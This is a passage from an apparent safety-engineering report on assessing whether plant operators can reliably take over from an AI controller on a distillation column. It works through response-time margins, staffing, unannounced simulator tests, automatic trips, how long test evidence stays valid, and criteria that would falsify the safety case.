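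The pressure would reach the trip setting 25 minutes after the AI's mistake. Cutting the steam takes four minutes to stop the rise, so the operator would have to act within 21 minutes of the mistake, which is 16 minutes after the alarm. The estimated response time of six minutes leaves a margin of ten minutes. With the spread of response times assumed earlier for the reactor, about 5% of responses would still be late. Adding a 1% chance of choosing the wrong action brings the total chance of failure to about 6%, so the claimed tenfold reduction looks justified if the alarm and the steam valve are reliable.

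So far, though, the evidence for it is an estimate from people who knew what was wrong and had nothing else to do. The 1% error rate is also taken from other work. CREST's *Behavioural Human-AI Reliability in Industrial Control Systems* describes a project to adapt human reliability methods to AI-supported decisions in industrial control, but the project has no results yet.

### One operator, three units

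A staffing assessment covers what else the operator would be doing at that moment. The hot afternoon that overloads this column's condenser is likely to overload the condensers on the other two units as well. If the operator spends five minutes on another unit's alarm first, only 11 minutes remain for this one. The chance of being late then rises from 5% to about 16%, which is too high for a tenfold claim.

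If the operator is busy a fifth of the time, the average chance of being late is about 7%, but that average applies only if busy periods and column upsets are unrelated. If hot weather causes both, the operator will nearly always be busy when this alarm sounds, and the safety case should use the higher figure for a busy operator. Losing cooling water, steam or electrical power across a site can have the same effect. The site should therefore assess each scenario together with whatever else its cause would disturb.

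The safety case should also account for breaks. An uncovered 30-minute meal break leaves the console empty for about 4% of a twelve-hour shift, which alone could use up much of the one-in-ten allowance. The cheapest remedy is usually to have a trained colleague cover the console. The safety case should identify who does this on the night shift and show that they aren't also the field operator.

The assessment also has to include people outside the control room. A field operator who is checking a gauge glass at one end of the site cannot also restart a pump by hand at the other, even though neither task looks demanding by itself.

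### Testing with failures nobody announces

The site can replace the desk estimate by testing its operators in a simulator without telling them that the AI will fail. They should believe the session is about something else, such as a new procedure. The test should resemble a normal shift, with the AI running the column well for two or three hours before the thermometer drifts, and other units setting off their usual alarms. Every operator should face this failure once, before hearing about it from colleagues.

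Sessions should also include cases where the AI makes an unusual but safe move. Otherwise, an operator who switches off the AI at every opportunity would get a perfect score, then cause needless upsets in the real plant.

Suppose ten console operators take the test, and their median time is 8 minutes instead of 6. Several spent the extra time looking for a cooling fault because they hadn't considered that the AI could be wrong. With 8 minutes needed and 11 available, about 30% of responses would be late or wrong, so the site can claim only about a threefold risk reduction.

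Testing ten operators cannot prove a claim of tenfold risk reduction, even if they all pass. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, a site would need 29 passes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. Few sites have 29 console operators for one unit, but companies with similar columns could pool their results if their operators, screens and AI are also similar.

Recording times gives more information than recording passes and failures, but ten results still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the spread is as assumed here, the true median could be as high as 11 minutes. The site should check whether its claim holds at both the measured median and 11 minutes.

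The site should test operators who have just spent months watching the AI, during an ordinary run of shifts. It can also include response times from real takeovers, since the control system logs when the alarm sounded and when the operator changed the steam target.

### Where the claims stand

Given these results, the site could lower its claim for the pressure scenario to threefold, add staff or give operators more time. The last option is cheap because it only requires a lower steam target. The condenser can handle 9 tonnes an hour on a hot day, so a target of 12 exceeds its capacity by 3. Capping the target at 10.5 halves the excess and roughly halves the rate at which the pressure rises. The alarm then comes 40 minutes before the trip, and the operator has 36 of those minutes to respond.

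The next table gives the whole calculation. Times count from the AI's mistake.

| | Pressure, steam up to 12 t/h | Pressure, steam capped at 10.5 t/h | Exposed tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Onset** | AI adds too much steam | AI adds too much steam | AI lowers the level while the liquid gets denser |
| **First cue** | Alarm at 5 min | Alarm at 10 min | Gauge glass, as late as 300 min |
| **Trip or accident** | Trip at 25 min | Trip at 50 min | Violent decomposition at 150 min |
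| **Last useful action** | 21 min | 46 min | 140 min |
| **Time available** | 16 min | 36 min | None in the worst case |
| **Time required** | Median of 8 min, after 5 min on another unit | Median of 8 min, after 5 min on another unit | Makes no difference in the worst case |
| **Late or wrong** | 30% | 2% | At least two in three |
| **Evidence** | Ten unannounced simulator tests | The same tests and a new pressure calculation | Record of field rounds |
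| **Verdict** | Tenfold claim fails | Tenfold claim stands | Claim withdrawn |

With the cap, the claim still holds if the true median is 11 minutes, in which case about 5% of responses would be late. It also holds if response times are as widely spread as in the formaldehyde experiment, in which case about 8% would be late. If both are true, about 15% would be late and the claim fails. The site should therefore treat the claim as provisional until it has tested more people. It should also repeat some tests with the slower pressure rise, since operators may take longer when the situation looks less urgent.

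The tubes are exposed at 60 minutes, and action works only until 140 minutes. With a round every four hours, the field operator might not look until 300 minutes, which is 160 minutes too late. The chance that someone looks during the 80 minutes when action would work is at most one in three. **The safety case therefore cannot claim that a person will intervene in time**, and training cannot change that.

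Hourly rounds seem to give operators enough time to intervene in most cases, because the field operator would find the problem with at least 20 minutes left. If the field and console operators together needed a median of 14 minutes to respond, only about 5% of responses would be late, averaged over the field operator's possible arrival times.

Operators may not notice the reading that matters. Suppose the AI exposes the tubes once every 20 years. Hourly rounds would produce about 175,000 readings in that time, of which one or two matter. Bainbridge pointed out that people write down numbers without noticing them, and the sight glass at Texas City had been unreadable for years. A claim that depends on someone noticing one reading in 175,000 is no stronger than the earlier claim, even though the timing calculation shows that operators could intervene in time.

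An automatic trip should handle this hazard. The site could fit a level switch that does not depend on the liquid's density, such as a vibrating fork whose vibration changes when the liquid drops below it. A switch at 42% would close a separate steam valve while the tubes at 38% were still covered. In this scenario the level takes about 14 minutes to fall from 42% to 38%, which is ample time for a valve that closes in under a minute.

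The site would also have to raise the AI's lowest level target from 40% to 50%. If the liquid is 10% denser than the gauge assumes, the actual level is about 45% when the gauge shows 50%, which is safely above the switch. The higher minimum alone prevents this scenario, but the trip would still work if the gauge stuck or the liquid became denser than expected.

If the AI exposed the tubes once every 20 years and field rounds caught a third of these events, an accident would happen about every 30 years. Adding a trip that fails one time in 100 would lengthen that to about 3,000 years. People would still have checks to do, but they wouldn't have to act before a deadline. Each week an engineer can compare the gauge with the glass, and a technician can test the switch. Adelard expects human oversight of highly autonomous systems to consist largely of this kind of later review.

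### How long does the evidence last?

Test results describe operators only as they were on the day of the test. A site wouldn't rely on a trip that nobody had tested for ten years, and it can apply the same standard to an operator's ability to take over. If the capped column's alarm and steam valve together fail 3% of the time, the tenfold claim holds as long as the operators' median response stays below about 12 minutes.

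The site could test different operators one, three, six and twelve months after they last controlled the steam manually. If the median time passes 12 minutes somewhere between six months and a year, every operator should practise at least every six months. The site shouldn't rely on an operator who has missed a practice session until they have made it up.

Real handovers could also give operators practice, but they bring their own risks. The 61508 Association's *AI and Functional Safety* (2024), a set of slides from a safety engineering group, treats the handover itself as a hazard and considers what happens if it is too fast, too slow, too frequent or too rare. If the column's AI handed over control of the steam ten times a shift, operators would have less time for the other units. If it handed over once a year, most operators would never have taken over from it. The safety case should give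 acceptable ranges for the speed and frequency of handovers, and someone should check that the plant stays within them.

Changes to the AI can immediately invalidate the evidence. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change in a continuously learning system would be safe. A site should therefore lock the model and treat each new version as a change to the plant. Before an update, it can replay every recorded upset and every failure from the simulator tests through both versions. If the new version moves the steam faster, the time available to operators has changed. If it moves the targets in a different pattern, operators may no longer recognise a mistake, and the site has to repeat some of the unannounced tests.

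The plant can also change while the model stays the same. At Moerdijk, scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with the liquid used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, nobody repeated the test, and the two reacted. According to findings from the 2023 nuclear sandbox, published by ONR, companies should assume that existing training data is inadequate whenever an AI moves to a new operation, and should analyse the hazards of each way of using the AI. For the column, a new feedstock or the first start-up under AI control would require a fresh analysis even if the code had not changed.

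Gradual change has no date to trigger a review. Chambers warns that both periodic and triggered reassessments can miss risks that vary with time. For example, the column's condenser might lose capacity over a summer. The site can deal with this by tracking the assumption itself, here the steam flow at which the pressure starts to rise. If that falls from 9 tonnes an hour to 8, a target of 10.5 exceeds the condenser's capacity by 2.5 instead of 1.5, and the 36 minutes shrink to about 20.

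### What would prove the case wrong?

Safety cases can become paperwork. Leveson argues that companies often assess safety after most of the design is complete, when fixing a serious problem would be very expensive. The pressure not to find one then turns assurance into what she calls "a pro forma effort". Her example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that the aircraft's assessors had focused on showing that it was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be.

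It helps to do the analysis before installing the AI, when the site can change a steam limit in an afternoon and fit a level switch during the next planned shutdown. Once the AI is saving money, the same changes look like a cost.

The site can also commit itself in advance to results that would count against its own case. For the column, any of these should suspend the claim about the operator:

- The median response in unannounced tests passes 12 minutes.
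- The pressure rises faster than 0.05 bar a minute while the AI is in control, in the plant or in a simulation.
- Shift records show that operators regularly need more than five minutes to reach this alarm.
- Operators acknowledge the high-pressure alarm several times without doing anything, and the pressure comes down by itself.
- An operator delays stopping the AI to ask for permission.

A sixth result, a difference of more than five percentage points between the gauge and the sight glass, would count against the trip. It would mean that the liquid is denser than the site assumed or that the gauge is faulty, and someone has to find out which before the AI resumes control of the level.

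These tests are useful because the site could fail them, whereas almost any training record would support the claim that "operators are trained and competent". A count of completed drills is not much better evidence if everyone knew the drills were coming. A site that has never recorded a late response has probably not been checking for them, since even the successful version of the column's claim implies one late or wrong response in about 45.

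Failed tests are useful only if someone has to act on them. Managers at Texas City had plenty of evidence that start-ups went beyond the gauge's range, but they treated this as normal. The safety case should specify who will withdraw the claim when a limit is passed, and what will change at the plant that day, such as lowering the steam cap or switching to the old controller. That person should not also be responsible for meeting the production target.
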